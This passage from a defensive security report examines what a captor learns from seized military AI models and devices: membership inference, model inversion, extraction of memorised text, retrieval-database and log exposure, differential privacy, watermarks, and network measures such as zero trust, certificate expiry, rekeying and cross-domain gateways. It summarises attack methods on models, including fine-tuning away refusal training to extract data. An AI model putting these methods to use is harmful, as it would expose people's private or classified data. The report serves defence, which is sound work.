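A model cannot use all of that space to memorise training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 3 million weights hold 1.35 megabytes, or 13.5 bytes per picture. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work. These figures come from text models, and a detector may differ, but it would have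 to store thousands of times more to hold its whole dataset.

This limits the total the model can store, but not how much it stores of any one picture. In principle, 1.35 megabytes could hold one whole picture or a thousand tiny ones. A detector could store a few unusual pictures fairly well and almost nothing of the others.

A language model can store far more, and text takes up far less space. At 2 bits each, 20 billion weights could hold 5 gigabytes, or about 2.5 million pages of 2,000 characters. Developers often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller added set, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per weight in one model and reports this as a lower bound. At that rate, even an adapter with 100 million weights could hold about 12,500 pages, which might be every order and report that a headquarters used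 to train it.

### Was this picture in the training set?

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) introduced the standard method. A model is often more confident about examples it was trained on. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target, on data he chose, so he knows which examples each one was trained on. He then trains a second program to distinguish the shadow models' answers about training examples from their answers about other examples, and applies it to the target's answers.

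A captor who has the weights can better tell whether an example was in the training data than one who sees only the model's answers. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* explains that he can also use the model's error on each example and its gradients. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) probed the model's internal layers to produce an image, then gave that image to an existing membership test. This substantially improved detection of training examples at low false-alarm rates on several image datasets.

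Detectors leak this information too. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, drew a detector's predicted boxes on a blank picture and trained a classifier to tell from the drawing whether the detector had been trained on the original. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) tested whether a whole set of pictures had been part of a YOLO detector's training data, using only the time the detector took to process them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that robots that follow written instructions can reveal something about their training data through their movements alone.

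These tests work less well on models trained on very large datasets. Morris and colleagues found that a model memorises training data until it reaches its capacity and then relies more on general patterns, so each extra example makes the others harder to detect. They predict that most modern language models were trained on too much data for a test to show reliably whether an average item was included.

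False alarms are a serious problem for the captor as well. Suppose a test correctly flags 20 percent of training pictures and wrongly flags 1 percent of other pictures. If 100 of the captor's 10,000 pictures were in the training set, the test flags 20 of those and 99 others.

The captor also has to have the picture already, and he learns only whether the model was trained on it. That can still matter, because an army could test video from its own drones on a captured model to find out whether the enemy had intercepted the video and used it for training.

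Adversarial training, which makes a detector harder to fool, can make this attack easier. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that leakage increases with robustness. An army can probably accept the leakage if it trains on open or widely shared footage, but if the pictures are secret, it has to weigh the leakage against the risk that the detector will be fooled.

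### Rebuilding pictures from the weights

Model inversion starts with no picture at all. The captor picks a class, such as "tank", and searches for an input that the model strongly recognises as one:

x* = argmin [L(x, y) + λR(x)]

Here y is the class, L is the model's error, R is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural, and λ is the weight given to that penalty. The penalty is necessary because the model also confidently labels many meaningless patterns "tank". The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains that using knowledge of what natural pictures look like steers the search towards plausible images. It also makes the results easy to misread, because a convincing detail may come from the attacker's idea of a natural picture and not from the training data.

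The result usually resembles a typical member of the class more than any particular photograph. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) rebuilt pictures resembling the training data from a classifier's weights alone, but on standard test sets whose pictures are about 30 pixels wide. A blurred picture of a typical tank is useful to a captor mainly if the owner removed the class names from the file and the captor wants to know what "class 7" is.

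An attacker can sometimes recover actual training pictures from a model. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) demonstrated this on classifiers built on large public image models. In this design, the public model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content, and the developer trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. The attack recovers training embeddings from the classifier and turns them back into pictures. The experiments used photographs of food and wildlife, but a military developer with a few secret pictures and a public model might choose the same design. The result is much weaker evidence about a YOLO detector trained on millions of frames, because such a detector has a different structure and far less capacity for each picture.

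### Getting memorised text out of a language model

To extract text from a language model, a captor gives the model the beginning of a document and lets it continue. If the model has memorised the document, it assigns a high probability to each correct token (a word or part of a word). The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even at 90 percent per token, the model reproduces a 50-token passage exactly only about once in 200 attempts.

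*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word when given its opening words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences, with higher rates for sequences that appear repeatedly.

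Fine-tuning on a small private collection is probably closer to what an army would do. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on company emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number, and then gave each model the text that came before each number. The table shows how often each model produced the exact number.

| Model | Email seen once in training | Seen twice | Seen three times | Seen five times |
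|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 94.4% |

The model's confidence also helped separate real numbers from invented ones. It was higher for a correct number than for a wrong one about 91 percent of the time.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found, by contrast, that models fine-tuned with LoRA resist extraction well. The email experiment also used LoRA, so the method alone does not explain the difference. Part of the reason is probably that the attacker in the email experiment had the exact text before the secret. A captor will often have similar text, because military orders and reports follow fixed templates and he can copy the headings from papers found in the same command post. Call signs and grid references also recur in many documents, which makes them easier for the model to memorise.

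Training a model to refuse requests for its training data will not stop a captor who has the weights, because he can fine-tune the model as much as he likes. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface to weaken its chatbot training, and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles.

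A captor can still wrongly conclude that he has recovered training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that reproducing a text does not prove that a model memorised it, because a capable model can copy text from the question. A captor who asks about an attack on a certain bridge may get a convincing but invented plan.

### Retrieval databases and logs

Many language-model systems keep their documents outside the model, where a captor can get them far more easily. In a retrieval system, software cuts the documents into passages and stores each one with its embedding. When an officer asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding and adds those passages to the question. The model can then answer from documents it never trained on.

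The passages are ordinary text, so a captor who can read the database gets every document word for word, with no guessing and no invented answers. A hundred thousand pages take up about 200 megabytes, which he can copy in seconds. By comparison, the email experiment recovered between a third and a half of the phone numbers that appeared once in the training data, and only because the attacker knew the text that came before them.

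Deleting the passages and keeping only their embeddings does not protect the text. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University reconstructed 92 percent of short texts exactly from their embeddings. They needed the program that made the embeddings, which a captor would find on the same server.

Logs can be just as revealing. A record of questions and answers shows what the staff were planning and what they did not know. Thirty officers who each ask 40 questions a day produce 36,000 entries in a month. If ten of those questions are about the depth of the same river, the captor can guess where the brigade means to cross. Drones have the same problem on a smaller scale. Scaleout's design stores every detection with its time, and the V2U can carry images of its route alongside its model. Drone makers should examine these files before considering what a captor could reconstruct from the weights.

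Retrieval does have one security advantage. Staff can delete a single document from a database, while reliably removing its contents from trained weights usually requires retraining the model without it.

### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect a model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every set S of possible models, the training method M must satisfy:

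Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the record can affect the model, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To meet this condition, developers limit how much each record contributes to each training step and add random noise. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a membership test that wrongly flags 1 percent of records outside the training data can recognise at most 2.7 percent of those in it. At ε = 8, a common choice, the formula guarantees nothing useful in this example, though real attacks usually recognise far fewer training records than it allows.

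RAND recommends differential privacy together with encrypted weights in its catalogue of security measures, but does not estimate the drawbacks. The main one is lower accuracy. In 2022 a DeepMind team reached 81 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at ε = 8, while ordinary training reaches well over 95 percent. VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy and released in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Accuracy usually falls less when developers start from a public model and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning.

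Accuracy tends to fall most for rare targets. A detector may be trained on only 50 pictures of a new air-defence radar, and a method that limits each picture's influence makes it hard to learn from so few.

Video creates another difficulty, because the guarantee applies to one record. If the owner counts each frame as a record at ε = 1, ten frames of the same vehicle are protected as a group only at ε = 10. To hide the vehicle, the owner has to treat the whole video as one record. That leaves far fewer records, so the noise reduces the model's accuracy more.

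The drawbacks of differential privacy are large relative to its benefit for a small detector trained on millions of frames, which probably leaks little of its training data already. Differential privacy makes more sense for a language model that has to train on secret documents. It does not protect a retrieval database or stop a captor from running the model.

### What a watermark can prove

A watermark helps an owner recognise a copy of their model. One common method is to add secret test pictures with deliberately wrong labels to the training data. With 50 such pictures and ten possible labels, a model that guessed at random would match about five of the owner's labels, so a captured enemy model that matched 40 would almost certainly be a copy.

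If the captor reused the weights unchanged, the owner could compare the files. A watermark is more useful when the owner can run the suspect model but can't read its weights, or when further training has altered them. But further training can also weaken the watermark, and a model trained only on the original's answers may never learn it. Watermarks in a language model's text are even easier to remove if the program running the model adds them as it chooses each word, because a captor who runs the weights can skip that step.

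Including 50 secret pictures with wrong labels among 100,000 training pictures hardly affects the model's accuracy. The more serious problem is that each secret picture also creates a hidden way to fool the model. If the owner taught a detector to ignore any truck with a certain symbol, a captor who found the symbol could paint it on his own trucks. The secret pictures should therefore show things that nobody could reproduce on a battlefield.

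Proof of copying has limited value against an enemy because it will not make the enemy stop. It is more useful for tracing a copy's source. If a defence ministry puts a different watermark in the version it gives each partner or brigade, it can use the watermark in a model recovered from an enemy drone to identify whose copy the enemy had.

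## How does a network survive the capture of one of its devices?

A captured tablet that can still log in to its army's network gives the enemy new positions, orders and messages until someone cuts off its access, whereas a captured AI model provides nothing new after the day it is taken. The best public evidence that armies try to use captured devices this way comes from Ukraine.

### Captured tablets and phones in Ukraine

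In August 2023 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that it had blocked an attempt by Russian military intelligence to enter the Ukrainian forces' system for exchanging combat data. According to the SBU, the hackers started from tablets that Russian troops had captured on the battlefield, intending to use the tablets' existing access and spread malware from them. Investigators found nearly ten malware samples. Illia Vitiuk, who headed the SBU's cyber department, said in NPR's *Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations* (2023) that some hacker groups had moved closer to the front to get hold of tablets.

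The malware was Infamous Chisel, which British, American and allied agencies analysed later that month. It collects military data and settings, copies files that hold passwords and keys, and opens a hidden channel through which an operator can log in. About every two days, it scans the local network and records which other devices answer. NCSC's *Infamous Chisel* (2023), the British edition of the analysis, says this scan shows "a clear intention to interact with other nearby hosts".

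The SBU says the operation began with captured tablets, and the technical analysis is at least consistent with that claim. Infamous Chisel survives a restart by running in place of an Android system file, but someone with administrator rights must first replace that file with the malware. A captor has time to get those rights, though a skilled hacker could also get them remotely.

Vitiuk told NPR that the damage from one tablet would be limited, because Ukraine divides its systems into segments and a captor would probably see only what the tablet's user could see. Segmentation is a good design, but it covers only the systems that Ukraine controls. Some of the malware collected the settings of Starlink satellite terminals, which the Russians could use to locate units. Vitiuk thought they might have learned about "hundreds" of terminals.

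Captured phones have given Russia a simpler way to read soldiers' messages. The encrypted messaging app Signal lets a user link several devices to one account, usually just by scanning a code with the phone. The Google threat-intelligence report *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) describes how Sandworm, the group associated with Infamous Chisel, helped troops at the front link the accounts on captured phones to Sandworm's own servers. Signal then treats the server as another of the soldier's devices and sends new messages to it as well as to the phone, so Sandworm can read them without breaking the encryption.

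Google's researchers have reported for years on hacking groups that exploit captured phones. *Unearthing APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024) described a long-running Sandworm campaign that helped ground forces extract messages from captured phones and find targets in them. *From the Battlefield to Your Phone* (Prokopenkov, 2026) describes a second group, UNC5792, that also gathers intelligence from phones seized on the battlefield. Prokopenkov attributes this group to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

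Destroying a captured phone does not help once the enemy has linked another device to its Signal account. In RUSI's *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*, Black explains that Signal delivers messages to a linked device without routing them through the phone. He quotes a Ukrainian expert who said that after a soldier was captured or killed, the Russians read his group's messages "for another month". Black also connects a lethal strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023 to someone breaking into a soldier's Signal account, though he does not say that a captured phone was involved.

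Black advises users to check their list of linked devices regularly, but a captured soldier can't do that. His comrades have to remove his account from every group, so somebody has to know which groups it belonged to.

### Checking every request

Many older networks check a device when it connects and then largely trust it. Zero trust drops that assumption. U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a strategy that treats networks as always at risk and makes every user and device prove themselves. When a soldier's tablet asks for the positions of nearby units, the network goes through this sequence:

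1. It identifies the user, for example by a PIN and a token.
2. It attests the device, which means checking cryptographic proof of the hardware and software it is running.
3. It checks whether the request makes sense for this user, place and time.
4. It grants the least access that the task needs, such as the map of one sector.
5. It logs the request and the answer.
6. It checks again after a set time, or sooner if something changes.

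How far a captor gets depends mostly on whether the tablet was unlocked when he took it.

| Check | Captured locked or switched off | Captured unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Fails without the PIN or token | Passes until the session ends |
| Attest the device | Passes unless the captor has altered the software | Same |
| Check the request | The captor does not get this far | Passes if he asks only for what the soldier usually saw |
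| Grant least access | The captor does not get this far | Limits him to the soldier's own data |
| Log the request | Records his failed attempts | Shows investigators what he saw |
| Check again | The captor does not get this far | Fails once the session ends or somebody reports the loss |

A captured tablet can pass attestation because of what the check measures. The network sends the tablet a random number, n. The tablet's security chip replies with a signature:

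s = Sign_k(n, h)

Here h is a fingerprint of the tablet's software, measured at startup, and k is a private key that should never leave the chip. The network verifies the signature with the matching public key and compares h with a list of approved values. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.

If a captor swaps a system file, as Infamous Chisel requires, h changes and the tablet fails attestation, provided the measurement covers that file. But a tablet he hasn't altered still passes wherever it is, because attestation checks what the device is running, not who is holding it. Attestation also depends on the chip keeping k secret, and some chips don't. For example, a cheap attack recovered an Intel server's attestation key.

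#### The cost of logging in once

A tablet captured while unlocked is dangerous until its session ends. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that an early version of the US Army's new battlefield software required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the makers to let soldiers log in once while further security checks ran in the background.

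If a tablet asks for a PIN every 15 minutes, a captor who takes it unlocked at a random moment has an average of 7.5 minutes before it locks. If it asks only once per 12-hour shift, the captor has an average of six hours. But the 15-minute interval requires 48 logins a shift. At 20 seconds each, the soldier spends 16 minutes entering the PIN, possibly under fire, and soldiers who find that intolerable will tape the PIN to the case.

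A single login is therefore reasonable if the background checks are good. The tablet could lock itself when it moves away from a small radio token that the soldier wears, although this fails if the enemy captures the soldier too. The network could flag a tablet that has moved behind enemy lines or suddenly requests another brigade's plans. A patient captor will avoid both triggers by leaving the tablet near where he found it and only watching the map, which matches the owner's normal use.

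The network's defense against such a captor depends on somebody reporting the loss. Once a report arrives, a connected network can revoke the tablet's access within seconds. It makes sense for an army to keep the report short and not to punish the soldier who makes it, because if he spends a day looking for the tablet before reporting it, the enemy has access to the network for that day.

### A unit cut off from headquarters

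Revocation works only if notice of it reaches the devices that must enforce it, and at the front it often won't. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often when about 10,000 soldiers tried the same battlefield software in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, even without a real enemy's jamming.

Networks limit the problem with certificates that expire. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device, and that other devices may accept it until a stated time. A captured device then loses its access even if no revocation ever arrives. The time for which another device will still trust it is:

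T = min(E, R + D)

E is the time left on the certificate, R is the time the crew takes to report the loss, and D is the time the news takes to arrive.

Suppose certificates last 24 hours and the enemy captures a tablet ten hours after its last renewal, so E is 14 hours. The crew reports the loss two hours later. If the network is working, D is a few seconds and the tablet is useless about two hours after capture. If the crew's unit has no link to headquarters for the next three days, headquarters will keep trusting the tablet for the full 14 hours. During that time, the captor can carry the tablet somewhere with a signal and may then have a better connection to headquarters than the unit does.

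The expiry date also applies to the unit's own devices. If certificates last 24 hours and every device renews its certificate just before the link fails, they all expire a day into a 72-hour outage. For the remaining 48 hours, the soldiers' tablets and radios cannot connect to one another, although none of them has been captured. Longer-lasting certificates solve this problem, but they also give a captor more time to use a captured device. The other option is to let something inside the unit renew the certificates.

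| Arrangement | Longest a captured device stays trusted | Unit's own devices shut out |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour certificates, renewed by headquarters | 24 hours | 48 of the 72 hours |
| 96-hour certificates, renewed daily by headquarters | 96 hours | Never |
| 24-hour certificates, renewed by a server in the unit | 24 hours, if the server refuses to renew it | Never, unless the unit loses the server |

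A local server looks best, but it must be told which devices are missing, or it will renew the captured one as well. A small unit can report this faster than a distant headquarters, since a sergeant can usually tell within minutes whose tablet is gone. The server should also require the soldier's PIN at each renewal, so that a tablet seized while unlocked can't renew itself.

The server is much more valuable to a captor than a tablet, because whoever controls it can issue himself certificates. Headquarters can limit the damage by authorising the server to renew certificates only for the unit's devices, and only for a short period, such as a hundred devices for four days. Any certificate a captor issues then works only for those devices' names and stops working when the server's authority expires. A second server in another vehicle would keep the unit working if it lost the first, but it would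 also give the enemy another server to capture.

Appgate, which sells network-access products, says small identity systems can already authenticate users and revoke access at a forward base or in a vehicle without any outside link. This claim would be more convincing with results from a unit that had lost both its link and some of its tablets.

Units could also let a device with an expired certificate keep a few low-risk functions. Another soldier's tablet might accept its position reports for another two days, marked as unconfirmed, but would not send it the target list. Soldiers would keep the information that stops them shooting at each other, and a captor could exploit this access only by sending false positions.

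All of this depends on accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts in a million drifts about five seconds in 72 hours, which is harmless. But many devices set their clocks by satellite, and an enemy who fakes the satellite signal could set a clock back a day so that the device accepts an expired certificate. Devices should therefore reject any update that moves their clocks back by more than a few minutes.

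Expiry closes only the network. The map already on the tablet stays there, and its protection depends on encrypted storage or a wipe.

### Why one lost radio can force everyone to change keys

Certificates work well when two devices communicate directly, but on a traditional combat radio net, everybody has to hear the same transmission. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) calls such a group a cryptonet, a set of stations that hold a common key. The key proves only that a sender belongs to the group, not which station is transmitting, so the others cannot simply ignore the captured radio. They have to stop using the key, and until they do, the captor can listen and perhaps transmit.

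This happens more often in larger nets. If each radio has a 1 in 1,000 chance of capture on any day, a net of 50 radios loses one about every 20 days. A net of 1,000 radios loses at least one on 63 percent of days, so its users would have to change keys most days. According to the manual, the controlling authority, the official who manages a net and its keys, should keep each net as small as the mission allows. The drawback is that units in different nets can't hear one another without a relay or a second key.

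#### Sending new keys by radio

Soldiers can load a new key by hand, or the network can send it by radio, which is called over-the-air rekeying. The new key needs protection on the way, and encrypting it under the old shared key would be pointless because the captor has that too. Each radio therefore needs a key of its own. If radio i holds the individual key K_i and the new shared key is N, the controller sends every radio except the captured one the message:

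E_{K_i}(N)

The captor receives all these messages but can't decrypt any of them. For a net of 200 radios, the controller sends 199 messages. At 100 bytes each and 2,400 bits a second, a slow rate for a military radio, that takes about a minute. The main delay comes from radios that are switched off, jammed or behind a hill. Until they receive the new key, either they are cut off from the net or the net keeps using the old key and the enemy keeps listening.

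Larger groups can use a tree of keys. In 1999 three NSA researchers published a scheme in which each radio also shares keys with progressively larger subgroups, so that one message can serve many radios. In a group of 1,024 radios, the controller can shut out a captured one by sending 19 encrypted keys instead of 1,023. Each radio stores 11 keys instead of two, which takes little extra memory.

Individual keys do not help if the crew never reports the radio missing, because the controller will then send the new key to the captor too. A unit that is cut off may also lack permission to make new traffic keys. Under the manual, higher headquarters normally makes them, and brigades and smaller units may do so only in an emergency and only if authorised. A unit that expects to lose contact should therefore get that authority before it leaves.

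#### From a week to minutes

*America's Pacific division keys in COMSEC modernization* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the US Army's 25th Infantry Division used to deliver encryption keys by sending people across the Pacific with handheld key loaders, which could take up to a week. If that had been the only way to replace a compromised key, the division would have had to stop transmitting or risk being overheard until the new key arrived.

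The division now also uses the Intermediary Application, software that sends keys over the network to staff with a secure laptop in what the division's signal officer calls near real time. If a unit expects to lose its connection, a manager loads the keys it will need onto a forward server beforehand. This solves much the same problem as the local certificate server and creates the same risk. The EP-3 that landed in China had nearly a month of future keys on board. A forward server should hold enough keys for the planned disconnection and one or two emergencies, but few more.

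Delivering keys by hand has a security advantage because the person who brings a key to a radio sees who is using it. A network that sends keys automatically has to rely on certificates, PINs and reports of lost devices to establish who has the radio.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Defense Department has ordered its organisations to adopt zero trust throughout the department by fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. Its 2022 strategy lists 91 activities that make up the target level, and more for an advanced level. DoD's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) links these goals to the department's existing catalogue of security controls and notes that many of the controls are already in the ordinary baseline.

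This helps administrators, who don't have to start again, but a list of completed activities is a weak guide to how a network would handle a captured tablet. An organisation could buy an identity system, a monitoring system and an attestation service, mark all three as complete, and still take two days to lock out a lost device because nobody at the front knows whom to call. A better test would be to take an unlocked tablet from a unit without warning during an exercise and time how long it keeps working.

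The department wrote the target mainly for office networks. In November 2025 it published separate guidance for operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, power supplies and machinery. When an office system rejects a doubtful request, the user can call the help desk, but a controller that rejects a valid command may shut down a radar's cooling. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand which functions continue when a check fails.

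This problem is harder to solve for weapons. A drone in flight has no user to identify, and an air-defence battery can't wait for a distant server to approve a shot at a missile that will arrive in 20 seconds. A drone that can restart without a person's help must also prove its identity without that help, so it can still do so after it is captured. Limiting each device to the access it needs still helps. A drone needs only to send its video and receive its own commands. If its key allows nothing else, a captor who gets the key can send false video and read that drone's commands, but he can't open the brigade's map.

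### The Army prototype memo

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) shows how easily a fast-moving project can leave out these limits. NGC2, the battlefield software from the Mojave exercise, combines maps, fire missions, drone control and planning on tablets and command-post computers. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir.

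On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in an internal memo. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025), a republished Reuters report, summarises the memo's main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or task, and the system did not log what users did. Some outside companies' applications had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

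Chiulli's findings were not specifically about captured tablets, but they imply that one unlocked tablet would have given a captor access to all the system's data, including classified data. Without logs, the Army could not have determined afterwards what the captor had read. Ukraine's segmented systems, if they work as Vitiuk described, would have exposed only the data available to that tablet's user.

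The makers and the Army did not dispute that Chiulli had written this, but they disagreed about how much it still mattered. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the team had already dealt with the concerns as a normal part of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's own explanation, which was "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

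Palantir's answer addresses only part of the criticism, because a platform with no known flaws in its code can still show everything to everyone if nobody has set up the permissions. Anduril's answer is plausible, since prototypes are meant to reveal such problems. Only four weeks passed between the memo and the replies, which is little time to build access controls for a whole system but may be enough to switch on controls that the products already had. Neither the companies nor the Army published test results that would let outsiders judge.

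The Army has since described a stricter process. By August 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and officials told Axios that each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked into it. These measures address the complaint about unchecked applications fairly well, but they are weaker evidence of protection against captured tablets, because the software would not detect anything unusual if a captor read the map through an approved application.

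A captured device could also expose more as the Army brings its data together. In GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey explains that the Army wants to gather data that now sits in separate places and run AI on it. Separate systems are inconvenient for commanders, but they stop a captor from reaching everything through one login, so the Army has to replace those barriers with permissions when it joins the systems. The U.S. Army announced in June, in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), that Anduril would lead the shared data layer as NGC2 moved from prototype to delivery. I Corps, the headquarters in Washington state that focuses on the Pacific, will receive core parts of it next. Units in the Pacific will work far apart and often lose their links.

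## What should be kept off the device, and how is that controlled?

The simplest way to protect a secret is to keep it off any device the enemy might capture. Armies do this partly by running separate networks for different levels of secrecy. But planners on the secret network want to see a drone's video, and the drone's crew needs the planners' target list, so some data has to cross between the networks.

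### Moving data between networks

A cross-domain solution is a controlled gateway that passes approved data between networks of different classification. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), contrasts it with a firewall, which connects networks at the same classification level. A cross-domain solution extracts the content from network traffic and inspects it, never forwarding the traffic directly. It lets through only a few kinds of content, such as messages and files.

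The most common type, which only gives access, lets someone at a secret-level workstation see and control a computer on a lower-classification network. This saves desk space but moves no files. Drones and tablets at the front depend on the transfer type, which moves data.

#### Drone video going up

Suppose a drone streams video over an unclassified link and staff on the secret network want to watch it. A typical gateway works like this:

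1. The unclassified side receives the video and ends the network connection. It discards the addresses and other headers and keeps only the content.
2. The content crosses a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other.
3. The gateway decodes the video into plain pictures and encodes it again, so malicious code hidden in the file's structure is unlikely to survive.
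4. Filters check the data that comes with the video, such as the drone's position, for the right format and plausible values.
5. The secret side opens a new connection and delivers the video.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* explains that ending one connection and starting another, called a protocol break, also stops attacks hidden in the headers. WWT's *Cross Domain Solutions 101* points out that re-encoding has to keep pace with the mission, so the gateway does it in real time or close to it. Everfox's *Secure Transfer of Drone Feeds* (2025) describes a commercial version that combines a hardware protocol break with software inspection, and lists physical theft of the drone among the threats. All three companies sell this equipment or advise on buying it, but they describe much the same design.

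A captor who can still transmit from a captured drone can send pictures through such a gateway to the secret network, but he can't read anything on that network. He could send old footage of an empty road as if it were live, and the filters wouldn't catch it because they check only whether a video is well formed.

#### A target list coming down

The main danger with data going down is that a secret leaks out with it. A target list in a fixed format is fairly easy to check. If each entry should contain a type, a position and a time, the filter can reject any entry with an extra field, such as the name of the informant who reported the target.

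Documents are harder to check because they can contain text, pictures, tables and hidden comments. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes breaking a file into simpler and simpler parts until ordinary filters can inspect each one. Gehani and Ciocarlie (2012), in *Composing Cross-Domain Solutions*, explain that one large filter is a poor answer because, as the content becomes more varied, the filter becomes too complex for its designers to prove mathematically that it works.

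Two US security controls each address a way that filters can fail. The first, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, calls for different filters for the same type of data, such as two picture filters built on different vendors' code, so that one flaw doesn't defeat both. The second, covered in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines*, puts the filters in a line so that no data can skip one.

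No filter can tell that a harmless-looking entry exposes a source. If only one informant could have seen a certain truck, its appearance on a target list may identify him. A person who knows the source can notice this, so some transfers require an authorised officer to read and release the data. But at a minute per target, reviewing a list of 300 takes five hours, and by then many targets will have moved. It makes sense for officers to approve the rules for fixed-format messages beforehand and to read only free text and pictures individually.

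### Raise the Bar and a gateway in the field

The NSA sets the security requirements for these gateways under a strategy called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy applies to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information, and to those sold for export. Adam says the NSA updates the requirements every year. Green Hills Software, a supplier, says a January 2022 White House memorandum requires agencies to report their progress towards meeting them.

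The NSA keeps the detailed requirements on restricted government sites, so outsiders cannot judge how well an approved gateway would resist a captor. But Adam says that tactical gateways, including those in vehicles, in aircraft and worn by soldiers, need active anti-tamper protection. "Active" presumably means that the gateway reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys. These gateways must also meet TEMPEST rules, which limit emissions that could reveal data. Mercury's *Cross-Domain Solutions* also lists tamper resilience among the Raise the Bar requirements.

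*Fires' Cell Transition to SBU-E* (Blazek and Cundiff, 2025), written by two soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, describes how their brigade used one such gateway in an exercise. The brigade moved its artillery communications to an encrypted but unclassified network, while the division used a secret network. The gateway, the Tactical Cross Domain Solution (TACDS), handled traffic between the brigade's network and higher-level systems. The brigade successfully sent digital fire missions from its forward observers through to the guns.

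However, the gateway did not support the main data protocol of the Army's artillery software, so the soldiers had to set up their machines to use another format, which could carry only some of the messages. The airspace-management systems on the two networks were also incompatible, so soldiers read data off one screen and typed it into another. One mistyped digit in a map coordinate can misplace a target by a metre or by ten kilometres, depending on the digit.

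Some targets also changed from single points to circles on their way down from the secret network, which could lead a gun crew to fire at an area instead of a spot. Blazek and Cundiff do not say whether the gateway or the software caused this. Either way, checking a message for secrets does not show whether its meaning has changed.

#### If the enemy captures the gateway

An enemy who seizes a vehicle with a gateway in it will probably also get equipment from both networks. The data diode then protects very little, because the enemy can connect directly to the computer on the secret side. How much the enemy can reach on the secret network depends on whether that computer is unlocked and how soon the army revokes its access. The army has to revoke the keys for both networks, including any the gateway holds.

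A captor can also use the gateway's rules. A filter that blocks secret code names needs a list of them, and a captor who reads the list learns which words to look for in intercepted messages. He can also search the gateway for flaws that would let him attack other gateways of the same type. A flaw in a gateway is worse than one in a tablet because it may open a path from a network with a lower classification to a secret one.

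A gateway kept at a headquarters further back is less likely to be captured, but a forward unit that loses its link to that headquarters receives nothing new from the secret network.

### Why a filter cannot inspect a model

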